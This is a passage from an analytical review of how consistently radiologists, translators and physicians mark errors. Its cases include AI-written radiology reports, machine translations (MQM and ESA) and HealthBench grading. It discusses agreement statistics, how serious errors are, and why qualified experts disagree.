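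| Question | Krippendorff's alpha, all eight readers | Four breast radiologists | Four residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the draft leave out or add an important finding? | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.723 |
| Did it misuse or omit standard descriptive terms? | 0.595 | 0.646 | 0.586 |
| Did its overall category fail to match its own description? | 0.567 | 0.648 | 0.518 |

These values are much higher than any in the MAIRA-X study, but they come from yes-or-no questions about whole reports, which also made radiologists look more consistent in the head CT study. The researchers also excluded pairs with very few differences, so there was usually something to discuss. Readers overlooked some changes even though they were shown in color. One commented, "I missed that!" after seeing an explanation from GPT-4o, the language model the study was testing.

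In all these studies, the readers agreed about how a text differed from a reference report, which is easier to judge than what the scan shows. The reference report is itself one radiologist's reading, and Sharma and colleagues' reviewers wanted to correct such reports in 15.4% of their reviews. *TransXplainRRG* describes an AI-written report that mentioned a pacemaker visible on the X-ray but missing from the radiologist's own report. Annotators who compared the two texts could all wrongly agree that the AI had invented the pacemaker. Comparing reports with a reference therefore produces consistent labels partly because the annotators all rely on the same radiologist's reading of each image, so the labels don't show where radiologists would disagree about the image.

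### How serious is the error?

The language model that planted the errors in MetricEval-BodyCT was supposed to make every one clinically significant. The radiologists called only 29% of the errors they logged significant, meaning that the error would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. They called 71% of invented findings insignificant, and Corbière and colleagues explain that an added finding is often benign. Developers therefore can't assume that experts will agree that an error is serious because it was planted to be. The result doesn't show that the radiologists were too lenient, since the model's plan isn't a reference standard for severity.

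The two radiologists also differed from each other, and their agreement on the number of significant errors was only 0.40. Corbière and colleagues used chest X-ray datasets for comparison. In one, RadPref, three chest radiologists marked errors in 200 AI-written reports.

| Dataset | Errors per report | Significant errors per report | Share significant | Agreement on all errors (tau-b) | Agreement on significant errors (tau-b) |
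|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 1.64 | 1.17 | 71% | 0.81 | not given |
| RadPref | 2.64 | 1.36 | 52% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 2.64 | 0.77 | 29% | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The radiologists in RadPref also agreed less about significant errors than about all errors, but the drop was much smaller than in MetricEval-BodyCT. Some of the drop in MetricEval-BodyCT probably comes from low counts. Its reports average fewer than one significant error, so a single extra mark can move a report from the bottom of the ranking to near the top. The datasets also define significance differently. RadPref, for example, counts a false or missing finding as significant if the radiologist labels it urgent or actionable. The 0.40 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how well radiologists agree about severity in general, although both datasets suggest that they find it harder to agree on how severe an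 error is than on whether it exists.

This low agreement makes it easier for software to agree with the radiologists as well as they agree with each other. RadMatch uses a language model to list the findings in two reports, pair them up and grade the differences. Its count of significant errors in MetricEval-BodyCT correlates at 0.45 with the radiologists' counts, slightly higher than the radiologists' correlation with each other. For all errors, the radiologists agree more with each other, and RadMatch's correlation of 0.53 is lower than theirs.

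Corbière and colleagues also had radiologists check RadMatch's decisions on 60 reports, most of them AI-written. The radiologists confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted. Of the 100 errors it classed as significant, they kept 75 as significant, lowered 21 to insignificant and rejected four. They saw RadMatch's decisions before giving their own, which probably raised agreement, as seeing the first report does in peer review. But this would have raised agreement about both whether an error existed and how severe it was, so it is unlikely to explain why they agreed less about severity.

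In the MAIRA-X study, agreement on scores for whole reports was low overall (a Kendall's W of 0.44) and similar in each of the three groups of reviewers, where W was between 0.40 and 0.47. The difference between AI-written and original reports was not statistically significant. Residents and seniors accepted reports without changes about equally often, but residents gave more "critical" scores and seniors gave more "insignificant" ones.

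Because of this disagreement, Sharma and colleagues had the three most senior radiologists review every case that anyone had flagged as critical and decide by majority. The share of reports judged to have a critical error fell from 4.7% to 3.1% for AI-written reports and from 3.0% to 1.2% for original reports.

The study does not state the denominator for the critical error rates after the panel's review, so the share of critical flags that the panel upheld is uncertain. The confidence intervals around the earlier rates fit 1,800 reviews of each kind of report, so reviewers found a critical error in about 85 reviews of AI-written reports and 54 reviews of originals. If the later rates are also out of 1,800 reviews, the panel upheld about 56 and 22 of those findings, or two thirds and two fifths. If they are out of 600 reports, the panel confirmed a critical error in about 19 AI-written reports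 and 7 originals, but the number of reports originally flagged is unknown because several reviewers may have flagged the same one.

| Denominator after the panel's review | Share upheld, AI-written reports | Share upheld, original reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 reviews | 66% | 40% |
| 600 reports | 22–66% | 13–40% |

Two thirds and two fifths are therefore upper limits, so the panel rejected at least a third of the critical findings on AI-written reports and most of those on the originals. This again made the AI-written reports look worse relative to the originals. Their rate of critical errors was 1.6 times the originals' rate before the review and 2.6 times afterward, though the gap in percentage points hardly changed.

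The panel's decisions don't prove which flags were right. It reviewed only cases that somebody had already called critical, so it could lower the rates but not raise them. Its members were seniors, who were generally more lenient than residents. If that was true of these members, a panel of residents might well have upheld more flags. The panel members may also have been judging some of their own flags.

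In one published example, the original report described a moderate left pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung. One reviewer added that the edge of the heart looked slightly flattened, which raised the possibility of a tension pneumothorax, a condition in which trapped air builds up pressure and which can quickly be fatal. The other two reviewers accepted the report unchanged. If a developer kept only majority labels, the training data would not include this warning.

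Severity ratings sometimes depend on a rule that the annotators could have applied either way. In *TransXplainRRG*, a radiologist sorted 100 AI-written reports by whether their errors posed an immediate risk to the patient, a long-term risk, both or neither. The radiologist found some risk in 66 reports when errors about catheters, pacemakers and other devices counted, but in only 50 when they did not. The radiologist's view of what the reports had got wrong was the same in both counts.

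The readers of the breast reports had a similar difficulty. Most of GPT-4o's disagreements with them about descriptions were about whether a change of wording was clinically significant or only stylistic. Some supervisors at that hospital list the size and position of every cyst, while others write that both breasts contain benign cysts. A reader who prefers the list will think the shorter version omits something, even if another reader considers it a good summary.

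Showing people exactly where two reports differ can help them agree that there is a difference, but it is less help in agreeing on whether the difference matters. An extreme case is the RADPEER study in which 21 raters had the discrepancies described to them and their agreement still had a kappa of just 0.11.

FineRadScore, a tool from Huang and colleagues, uses a language model to compare an AI-written report with a corrected one, list the corrections and rate the severity of each error on a four-step scale. The model's ratings were closer to one radiologist's ratings than a second radiologist's were. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may be unfair, because the model had read the first radiologist's corrected report and the second radiologist had not. The model could rate only the errors that the first radiologist had corrected, while the second radiologist had to find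 errors before rating them.

### Same sentence, different correction

In another AI-written report from the MAIRA-X study, the disputed sentence describes a new central line that enters through the left side of the neck. According to the report, its tip lies in the upper part of the superior vena cava, the large vein that empties into the heart. That is a correct position. The three reviewers responded as follows:

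| Reviewer | Where the tip is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | In the right brachiocephalic vein | Critical error |
| Radiologist 2 | Malpositioned, looping into the lower right internal jugular vein | Critical error |
| Radiologist 3 | In the upper superior vena cava, as the report stated | No changes needed |

Radiologists 1 and 2 agree on which sentence contains an error and how serious it is, and disagree only about the correction. The internal jugular vein drains into the brachiocephalic vein, so they may have seen the same stray catheter and differed about how far it had gone. Sharma and colleagues' list of catheter positions classes both locations as incorrect, and a doctor who read either correction would probably reposition the catheter.

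If a model learns from the replacement text, the two corrections teach it to name different veins, and Radiologist 3's review implies that the original name was right. If a developer gave extra weight to the words that the annotator changed, as RLHF-V does, that weight would fall on the words the radiologists disagree about. A simpler label saying only that the catheter's position is wrong would lose some detail, but two of the three radiologists would agree with it.

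Another example is harder to interpret. The original report stated that there was no focal consolidation, meaning no solid-looking patch in the lung. Radiologist 1 replaced this with a finding of an opacity in the inner part of the right lower lung, possibly pneumonia or atelectasis. Radiologist 2 reported an opacity behind the heart and changed the heart's size from unremarkable to enlarged. Radiologist 3 changed nothing. The study describes Radiologists 1 and 2 as agreeing on the critical error. Both reported an opacity, but their wording doesn't make clear whether they meant the same spot. Only Radiologist 1 suggested possible causes, which a doctor might want to act on.

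Sharma and colleagues read through such cases and found that reviewers who flagged the same sentence often disagreed about how to correct it, but they do not give a rate. At most 17.6% of the 671 flagged items have matching corrections from two radiologists, and the true share must be lower because the examples include shared flags with conflicting corrections.

The number is missing partly because agreement between corrections is hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues counted edits to the same sentence as agreement, which gives credit for contradictory corrections. Comparing the words can miss corrections that do agree. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a radiologist writes that a patient is stable after bypass surgery with intact wires in the breastbone, and FineRadScore writes that the wires from the bypass surgery are stable. Huang and colleagues regard these as the same correction,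 but they score poorly on word overlap because they share few phrases. Comparing the types of edit is also unreliable, because where a radiologist deletes a line and inserts a new one, FineRadScore often rewrites the line in one step and can end up with the same text.

Other collections of line-by-line corrections have not shown how much radiologists agree. For ReFiSco-v1, Huang and colleagues had an experienced radiologist and a resident correct AI-written reports on 100 X-ray examinations from 14 patients. No two radiologists corrected the same report, so their agreement cannot be calculated. In an earlier collection, ReFiSco-v0, several radiologists did correct some of the same reports. When Huang and colleagues tested their software on these, they treated each radiologist's version as correct in turn. This kind of test can show whether software that is given one radiologist's corrected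 report recovers the changes that radiologist made, but not whether another radiologist would have made the same changes.

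## Do experts in other fields disagree as much when they mark spans?

Professional translators have marked errors in machine translations for more than a decade, and they disagree almost as much as radiologists do. People agree much more on some narrower tasks. Comparing these cases helps to separate disagreement specific to radiology from disagreement that affects span labels in general.

### How translators mark errors

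The usual scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A translator compares a translation with its source text, marks every span that contains an error, and gives each mark a category (such as mistranslation, omission or grammar) and a severity. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, a study from Apple, define a major error as one that may mislead the reader because the meaning has changed significantly. A minor error is noticeable but wouldn't mislead anyone. The score is a weighted count, and lower is better:

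score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

Two translators who mark the same span but disagree about its severity are four points apart, as if one had found four more minor errors. The score also doesn't show where the errors are. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) point out in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that an annotator who misses one error and marks another that isn't there can still arrive at the correct score.

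Much of the public data comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and developers already train on it. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on several years of MQM marks to mark errors. WMT now also uses a simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), which drops the categories and has annotators score the whole translation from 0 to 100. WMT (2026) chose a contrastive version for its latest round, in which annotators see competing translations together.

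Low agreement on MQM is an old complaint. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) calls the scheme "notorious" for it and reports an average kappa of about 0.51 at the level of sentences. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement between human annotators on three newer datasets. All the figures below are F1 scores:

| What has to match | WMT 2023, MQM, two language pairs | Web pages, MQM, 70 language pairs | WMT 2025, ESA, 14 language pairs |
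|---|---|---|---|
| Marks that share at least one character | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| The characters marked | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Marks of major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Marks of minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Passages without any error | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

F1 is close to zero for many of the rarer error categories. In the 2023 data, it is 0.04 for currency formats and 0.00 for register, which covers mistakes such as an overly informal pronoun.

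An F1 of 0.51 means that about half of one translator's marks touch one of another translator's marks. By a rough estimate, a given colleague in the MAIRA-X study repeated about 30% of a radiologist's flags. If radiologists flag 2.6% of sentences, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.28, compared with 0.51 for the translations from 2017. So translators seem to agree more, but some of the difference probably comes from the texts. Machine translations from 2017 had more obvious errors than a modern radiology report, and translators who mark more of a text will touch each other's marks more often by chance. Translators also agree less across the 70 language pairs, where F1 is 0.36.

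Severity has no consistent effect on agreement. Translators agreed more about major errors than minor ones in both WMT datasets, but the reverse was true in the dataset with 70 language pairs. In the radiology datasets, agreement was lower for significant errors than for all errors together.

### How much depends on the way of counting

Perrella and colleagues scored nearly the same 2023 annotations with a different measure. It pairs each mark with at most one of the other annotator's marks, gives partial credit for partial overlap, and counts long and short marks equally. Human agreement averages 0.39 on this measure, compared with the 0.43 and 0.51 in the table. They argue against counting any overlap as a match because this rewards long marks. Under that rule, a model's score went up when they added characters to both ends of its marks. Requiring identical boundaries penalizes small differences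 too heavily, since adding a few characters brought every model's score close to zero.

The results from WMT's 2025 contest vary even more. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of human ESA marks character by character, with half credit where only the severity differed. F1 ranged from 12% for English–Japanese and English–Chinese to 93% for English–Maasai, and averaged 40.0% across the 14 language pairs with two sets of marks. The paper's reported average of 47.5% results only if the two pairs without a second set count as perfect agreement.

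These figures pool all the marks for a language pair. If F1 is calculated for each translation and then averaged, the English–Japanese score rises from 12% to 64%, because a translation that neither annotator marked counts as a perfect match.

The highest figures are also misleading. If two annotators each mark a share p of the characters at random, they will both mark p² of the text on average, so F1 = 2p² / (p + p) = p. If each marks 90% of the text, chance alone gives an F1 of about 0.90. Annotators often marked whole passages of the Maasai translations as wrong, and Almaghout and colleagues found very low chance-corrected agreement on the quality scores for that language pair. The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence that annotators agreed about particular errors.

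For translations into Egyptian Arabic, F1 was 78%, and here the agreement was real. Krippendorff's alpha for the quality scores was above 0.90 for every type of text. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and annotators had to mark such a translation in full and give it zero. Applying a clear rule to a whole text is much easier than finding individual errors. The average F1 for the 12 language pairs other than Maasai and Arabic is 32%.

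### Language models as annotators

Software did far worse than people in the 2025 contest. GemSpanEval had the highest average of the main entries, but it scored 13.0% on the 14 language pairs where people averaged 40.0%.

The gap between models and human annotators is small on older data. Perrella and colleagues used four test sets known to have had different people annotate each translation. Human F1 ranged from 0.28 to 0.44, and the best model on each set scored between 0.30 and 0.40. The same model can have a small gap on one dataset and a large one on another. In the Apple study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a character F1 of 0.39 with human annotators on the 2023 data and 0.17 on the 2025 data, while human annotators had 0.43 with each other on both.

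The large gap in 2025 therefore depends on the dataset as well as the models. Models gave high scores to the Arabic translations that people rejected outright. Perrella and colleagues also warn that one person may have produced both sets of marks for some 2025 translations, which would inflate human agreement. Models may have seen the 2023 annotations during training, which would make them look better on the older data.

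Almaghout and colleagues found that at least 80% of the character positions that models gave did not match the text they had quoted, so the researchers searched for the quoted text and used the first match. But Juraska and colleagues report that 21% of the marked spans in one English–German dataset occur more than once in the text, often because they are punctuation or short common words. Searching for the first comma, for example, will often find the wrong one. This may partly explain why the four models' F1 for punctuation errors was between 0.02 and 0.06 in the 2023 data, while human annotators reached 0.28.

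A newer model did better on another set of texts. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in 225 machine-translated test questions in nine languages for *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026). Compared with the translators' marks, those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a character F1 of 0.48, and those of Meta's LLaMA-4 had 0.14. Only one translator worked on each language, so human agreement on these texts is unknown, but 0.48 is within the range that human annotators reach with each other elsewhere.

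A model that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is not necessarily accurate. Almaghout and colleagues caution against using such agreement to justify replacing human annotators, because the human marks are unreliable.

### Marking unsupported statements

Kasner and colleagues provide some evidence of how unreliable human marks can be when people look for statements that a source does not support. They had language models summarise structured data, such as weather forecasts, phone specifications and football results. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test then marked statements that contradicted the data or could not be checked against it, along with misleading, incoherent or repetitive text.

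The researchers checked 108 of these marks and judged 49 (45%) correct and 31 incorrect. Another 17 pointed to a real problem but had the wrong category, and the rest were partly correct or impossible to decide. The researchers also checked 216 marks by language models from early 2025 and judged 49.5% correct, about the same as for people. The comparison is rough, because half of the model marks came from a harder task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. The researchers also sampled the model marks evenly across error categories, so 49.5% isn't the share of all model marks that were correct. Only one researcher judged each mark.

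The model marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped with human marks on 24% of characters when the categories had to match, and on 51% when categories were ignored. A model can be right about an error where the human annotator marked nothing, marked a different stretch of text or chose another category. If a developer treats the human marks as the reference standard, such correct marks will count as false positives.

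The models are also much cheaper. Kasner and colleagues paid about $500 for crowd workers to annotate 1,000 texts, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60.

### A task on which people agree

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a span-marking task with much higher agreement. The researchers gave language models false statements, and annotators marked four kinds of phrases in the responses: explicit refutations ("that is false"), indirect pushback ("possibly an oversimplification"), praise for the user's statement, and confirmation of it.

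Two of the researchers marked the English responses independently, after practising together. Their span F1 was 0.77, and their kappa for whether a line contained each kind of phrase was 0.82. Span F1 was between 0.78 and 0.88 for German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, but those annotators edited labels that the lead annotator had made on an English translation. Starting from the same labels raises agreement, so the English result is the fairest to compare with other studies.

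Annotators agreed much more on this task than on others. The English pair reached 0.69 on gamma, a measure that aligns two sets of marks before scoring them. Experts who marked 18 propaganda techniques in news articles reached 0.31, according to figures quoted by Kasner and colleagues. Those articles averaged 914 words, whereas each pushback annotator looked at one line at a time, and a language model had helped choose lines likely to contain something to mark.

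The researchers had also removed the hardest judgements. They started with seven categories and merged or dropped the ones that led to disagreement in practice rounds. They gave up on marking places where a model repeated the false claim, because they often couldn't recognise a paraphrase of technical material. They also told annotators to ignore any factual statement that only an expert would recognise as a contradiction. Annotators mark nothing if a model states the correct fact without a phrase like "in actuality".

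The remaining task was to recognise phrases that any fluent reader can understand, but F1 for English was still only 0.71 for indirect pushback, compared with 0.87 for explicit refutation. The result shows that people can mark spans consistently, but not that experts could agree as well about whether the content of a text is wrong, which the annotators did not have to judge.

### What carries over from radiology

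In all these fields, one person's marks are an incomplete list of the errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026), annotators revised earlier marks, and the marks improved mostly because they found errors that the first pass had missed. Disagreements about pushback phrases also often arose because one annotator had overlooked a phrase and accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. Developers should expect experts to miss some errors whenever they are asked to mark everything. The problem is smaller if people mark only what they particularly like or dislike, because they then make no claim about the rest of the text. But experts may still disagree after the errors are pointed out to them, as the RADPEER study with 21 raters showed.

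A reference text helps annotators agree on some errors more than others. In the 2023 translation data, F1 was 0.36 for omissions and 0.26 for additions, which annotators can check against the source text. It was only 0.19 for awkward style and 0.18 for grammar, although both are more common. The error types ranked similarly across the 70 language pairs. The reference can also be wrong. Thellmann and colleagues describe an English test question that says "terrestrial plants" where it should say "planets". The German translation repeats the mistake, so an annotator has to decide whether that counts as a translation error.

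An X-ray is less helpful for identifying errors than a source text, because radiologists also disagree about what the X-ray shows. Agreement about translation errors is therefore a better guide to how well radiologists would agree when comparing two reports than when checking a report against an X-ray.

Agreement also depends on how good the text is. In the 2025 data, annotators mostly marked small, isolated errors in translations between widely used languages, and F1 was 35% for Czech–German and 31% for English–Italian. The much higher figures come from languages where translations often failed completely. As a model improves, its obvious errors disappear and the debatable ones remain, so agreement measured on a weak model's output will probably overstate agreement on a stronger model's. AI-written radiology reports are already among the difficult cases, since the MAIRA-X reviewers accepted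 nearly every sentence.

Poor annotation can also lower agreement. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, agreement between the two sets of human MQM scores was negative or close to zero, and Gemini agreed far better with one set than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect a problem with one of the sets, so the low agreement may not be due to hard translations.

Narrow definitions probably help in any field. Across the 70 language pairs, F1 was 0.25 for date formats and 0.23 for currency formats, but 0.10 for grammar, even though grammar errors were far more common. A developer could ask radiologists whether a catheter tip is in an acceptable position, instead of asking them to correct anything that seems wrong. This would reduce disputes over what counts as an error, but radiologists could still disagree about where the tip is.

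Translation offers less evidence about the replacement text in a correction label. Thellmann and colleagues' translators wrote corrected versions, but each language had only one translator, so there are no corrections of the same text to compare. Different corrections are also less of a problem in translation than in radiology. Two people can fix a sentence in different words and both be right, but if two radiologists place the same catheter tip in different veins, at least one of them is wrong.

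## Why do qualified experts mark different errors?

When one radiologist corrects a sentence and a colleague leaves it alone, the marks don't show whether the colleague overlooked the problem or noticed it and decided it didn't matter. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had panels of radiologists discuss the chest X-rays they had disagreed about, and sorted the disagreements into detection, thresholding and classification.

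### Overlooked, tolerated or explained differently

In a detection disagreement, one expert missed the finding. The usual example is a subtle fracture. On one X-ray, some of Duggan and colleagues' readers missed a broken rib but quickly accepted it once another reader pointed it out. An expert can also make the opposite mistake and flag a fracture that isn't there.

In a threshold disagreement, both experts see the same thing, but one of them thinks it doesn't count. Slightly prominent markings in the lungs may look normal to one radiologist and like mild pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) to another. Neither has overlooked anything, so they are usually just applying different standards. But if the profession has an agreed cut-off, an expert whose judgment contradicts it has made a mistake. In another of Duggan and colleagues' cases, most of the panel thought the heart was a normal size,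 but changed their minds when the one dissenter measured it against the width of the chest.

In a classification disagreement, both experts object to the text, but for different reasons. Both may see a white patch in the lung that the report left out, but one calls it pneumonia and the other calls it edema. The patient either has an infection or doesn't, so one of them may well be wrong, but the X-ray may not show which, so even careful radiologists can disagree. They can also both be right. One group of readers was split between edema and some other opacity on 51 X-rays, and decided after discussion that 15 of them showed both.

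The causes of disagreement vary by finding. Duggan and colleagues' readers disagreed about fractures only because some of them had missed one. They disagreed about edema and heart size mostly because they applied different thresholds, and about opacities mostly because they classified them differently. They disagreed about lung nodules for all three reasons.

Nobody has sorted the MAIRA-X flags this way, but their subjects give some idea. Sharma and colleagues used a GPT model to group them, and the most common were atelectasis (15%), fluid around the lungs (12%) and an enlarged heart (10%), all of which are partly matters of degree. Another 4% concerned surgical clips, which are metal and usually easy to see, so leaving them out of a report may well be a choice about what to mention. Sharma and colleagues also noticed that the hospital's radiologists differed in how much they wrote, particularly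 about catheter tips and minor or negative findings. Thresholds therefore probably explain a good share of the flags, though the list doesn't separate disputed flags from shared ones.

Some disagreement comes from the labels themselves. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026; a different Sharma from the MAIRA-X study) built *CheXthought*, a dataset of radiologists' reasoning, by having 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries explain aloud what they saw on chest X-rays. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.92 for pneumothorax but only 0.30 for pneumonia. It was lowest, at 0.23, for "pleural other", a catch-all for thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the lung's lining. The researchers conclude that ambiguous definitions cause more of the disagreement than rarity does, because fractures are also rare and had a kappa of 0.70. The comparison covers only a few findings, but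 it suggests that a vague error category can create disagreement between experts who see the same thing, since readers tended to name the particular abnormality instead of the catch-all.

The 0.92 for pneumothorax is surprisingly high. In Duggan and colleagues' study, two randomly chosen readers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for the same finding. Those readers had only the image, whereas most of the CheXthought images came with some clinical context, such as the reason for the examination, which often names or implies a pneumothorax. The two studies differ in many other ways, but a shared hint can make experts agree more even if it doesn't help them see more in the image.

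### Did the expert not see it, or dismiss it?

Brady attributes 60–80% of radiological errors to perception, meaning the radiologist missed something that was visible in retrospect, and the other 20–40% to misinterpretation. If those figures are right, most disagreements about missing findings should be detection disagreements.

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked while searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. The radiologists never looked at about 30% of the nodules they missed. They looked at another 25% for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine counted as a failure to recognise the nodule. They looked at the remaining 45% for longer, so they had probably seen something and decided it wasn't a nodule.

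*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, another review, points out that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single 600-millisecond limit will misclassify some errors. But the share of missed abnormalities that radiologists never looked at doesn't depend on that limit, and it may be smaller than 30%. In a study by Samuel and colleagues that the review cites, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed.

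The radiologist may therefore have looked at and rejected many of the findings that a later reviewer would record as "not seen". Span labels have the same problem, because an unmarked sentence doesn't show whether the expert read it carefully and accepted it or only skimmed it, and the expert may not know either. Samuel and colleagues also found that recognition failures were more common when an image contained more than one target. If marking text works similarly, an expert who has just found one error in a report is more likely to overlook the next.

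Experts also search differently. CheXthought's annotators used a cursor to trace the areas they were examining. Those who covered the largest area of the image matched the original report's findings 78.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for those who stayed near the centre. The original report is only one radiologist's reading, so the broad searchers weren't necessarily more accurate. Training raised agreement modestly, from an average kappa of 0.68 among second-year residents to 0.79 among fully qualified radiologists.

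### Thresholds can depend on skill

A low threshold can reflect low skill rather than high standards. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) modelled how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. They estimate that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm, and that less skilled radiologists therefore set a lower threshold for diagnosis. This is sensible for someone who has trouble telling sick patients from healthy ones, because they can only avoid missing sick patients by diagnosing more people.

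They estimate that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, reports that skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. In their model, policies that improve skill do better than uniform guidelines about when to diagnose.

An annotator who flags unusually many sentences may be compensating for uncertainty. If a developer told all annotators to use the same threshold for flagging, the less skilled ones might miss more errors.

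### How physicians' disagreements divide up in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical answers, has enough repeated grading to compare several possible sources of disagreement. A physician reads a conversation and a model's response, then decides whether the response meets a particular criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one response judged on one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

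Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model that treats each judgement as a sum:

judgement = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

Differences in how lenient physicians are in general account for 2.4% of the variance in the judgements, and differences in how easily responses satisfy each criterion account for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is residual variance.

The small physician effect means that a few unusually harsh or lenient graders are not the main source of disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no pair of medical specialties with significantly different rates of disagreement.

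Some of the residual that they interpret as disagreement about particular cases comes from differences between responses that physicians agree on. The model has no term for the quality of the response, so if two physicians both pass a good response and both fail a bad one on the same criterion, the difference between the responses goes into the residual. The rate of disagreement roughly indicates how large this part is. For judgements scored 0 or 1, the variance between two physicians on the same case is half the rate at which they disagree. Two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, so that variance is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18.

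| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| The physician's general leniency | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual: differences between responses that physicians agree on | about 23% |
| Residual: disagreement about the particular case | about 58% |

The last two rows are estimates from the published figures. By these estimates, case-by-case disagreement is still by far the largest part of the variance, but its share is closer to three fifths than four fifths.

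That part also combines two kinds of variation, which Borgohain and Mariathas distinguish with terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Pattern noise is a physician's consistent reaction to a certain kind of case. One physician might insist on an emergency referral for any chest pain but be relaxed about drug doses, while another does the opposite. The two could be equally lenient on average, so the physician effect would not capture this difference, even though they would disagree in the same way every time. Occasion noise is chance variation within one person, who might have given a different answer on another day.

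When two physicians in HealthBench split between "yes" and "no" on the same case, the cause could be a consistent difference between them or occasion noise, meaning that the same physician might answer differently another time. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data don't show whether either would have repeated their answer. Most cases (94.1%) have only two graders, so we also can't tell which one is out of line with other physicians. More graders would help with that, but only repeated grading by the same person can measure occasion noise.

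Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20–40% of the residual. They base this on a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. The estimate is a guess from a very different task, but radiologists also often change their minds when they reread scans. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists read 65 lung CT scans twice, and each changed their verdict on 11 to 21 of them. A radiologist in *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score* graded 1,208 chest X-rays twice and put 69% of them in the same severity class both times. Nearly all the others moved by one class.

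### Missing context matters more than medical ambiguity

For part of HealthBench, a separate group of physicians had sorted the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Some had reducible uncertainty, because information was missing or the wording was unclear. Others had only irreducible uncertainty, because there is no clear medical answer.

| Type of question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
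|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | |
| Only irreducible uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians disagreed no more on questions where the medicine is unsettled than on straightforward ones, perhaps because they all know that such questions are open and accept any answer that admits it. But when the patient's age or symptoms are missing, each physician has to imagine the rest of the case, and they may imagine different patients.

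This finding is encouraging for people who design annotation tasks, because they can supply missing information. However, the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison is also observational, so the types of question may differ in other ways, including the criteria the physicians applied.

Using clinical context made little difference to accuracy in CheXthought. Sharma, Long and colleagues compared readers of the same X-ray who mentioned the context in their reasoning with those who didn't. Those who mentioned it matched the original report only 1.4 percentage points better on average, doing better on 29.4% of the images and worse on 26.7%. The context was probably available to every reader of these images, so the comparison doesn't measure how much withholding it would reduce accuracy.

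### What could produce so many lone flags?

In the MAIRA-X study, 82.4% of the flagged items had a flag from only one of three reviewers. Reviewers with the same standards would produce this percentage if they each missed most errors, so it doesn't establish that most flags are personal opinions.

Suppose that every item is a real error and each of the three reviewers independently catches it 17% of the time. The chance that exactly one reviewer catches it is 3 × 0.17 × 0.83², or 35%, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. So 35/43, or 82%, of the flagged items would have only one flag. Now suppose that three quarters of the flagged items are ones that only one reviewer would flag, and that each reviewer catches the remaining errors 60% of the time. Of those remaining errors that get flagged, 31% would have only one flag. The total share of items with one flag would then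 be 75% + 25% × 31%, or 83%, which is almost the same as in the first case.

Whether a majority vote helps a developer depends on which of these two possibilities is true. If every flag is a real error, the three reviewers together miss more than half of the errors, and a majority vote would discard 82% of the correct flags. If most flags are personal, a majority vote would remove all the personal ones and keep about 70% of the shared errors that anyone flagged.

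The share of items flagged by all three reviewers should be about 1% if every item is equally hard to catch, and about 6% if most flags are personal. Sharma and colleagues show the actual share only in a chart, but their other numbers allow an estimate. The 671 items have roughly 855 marks. If 553 items have one mark and the other 118 had two each, there would be 789 marks. The remaining 66 or so must be third marks, which means all three reviewers flagged about 10% of the items.

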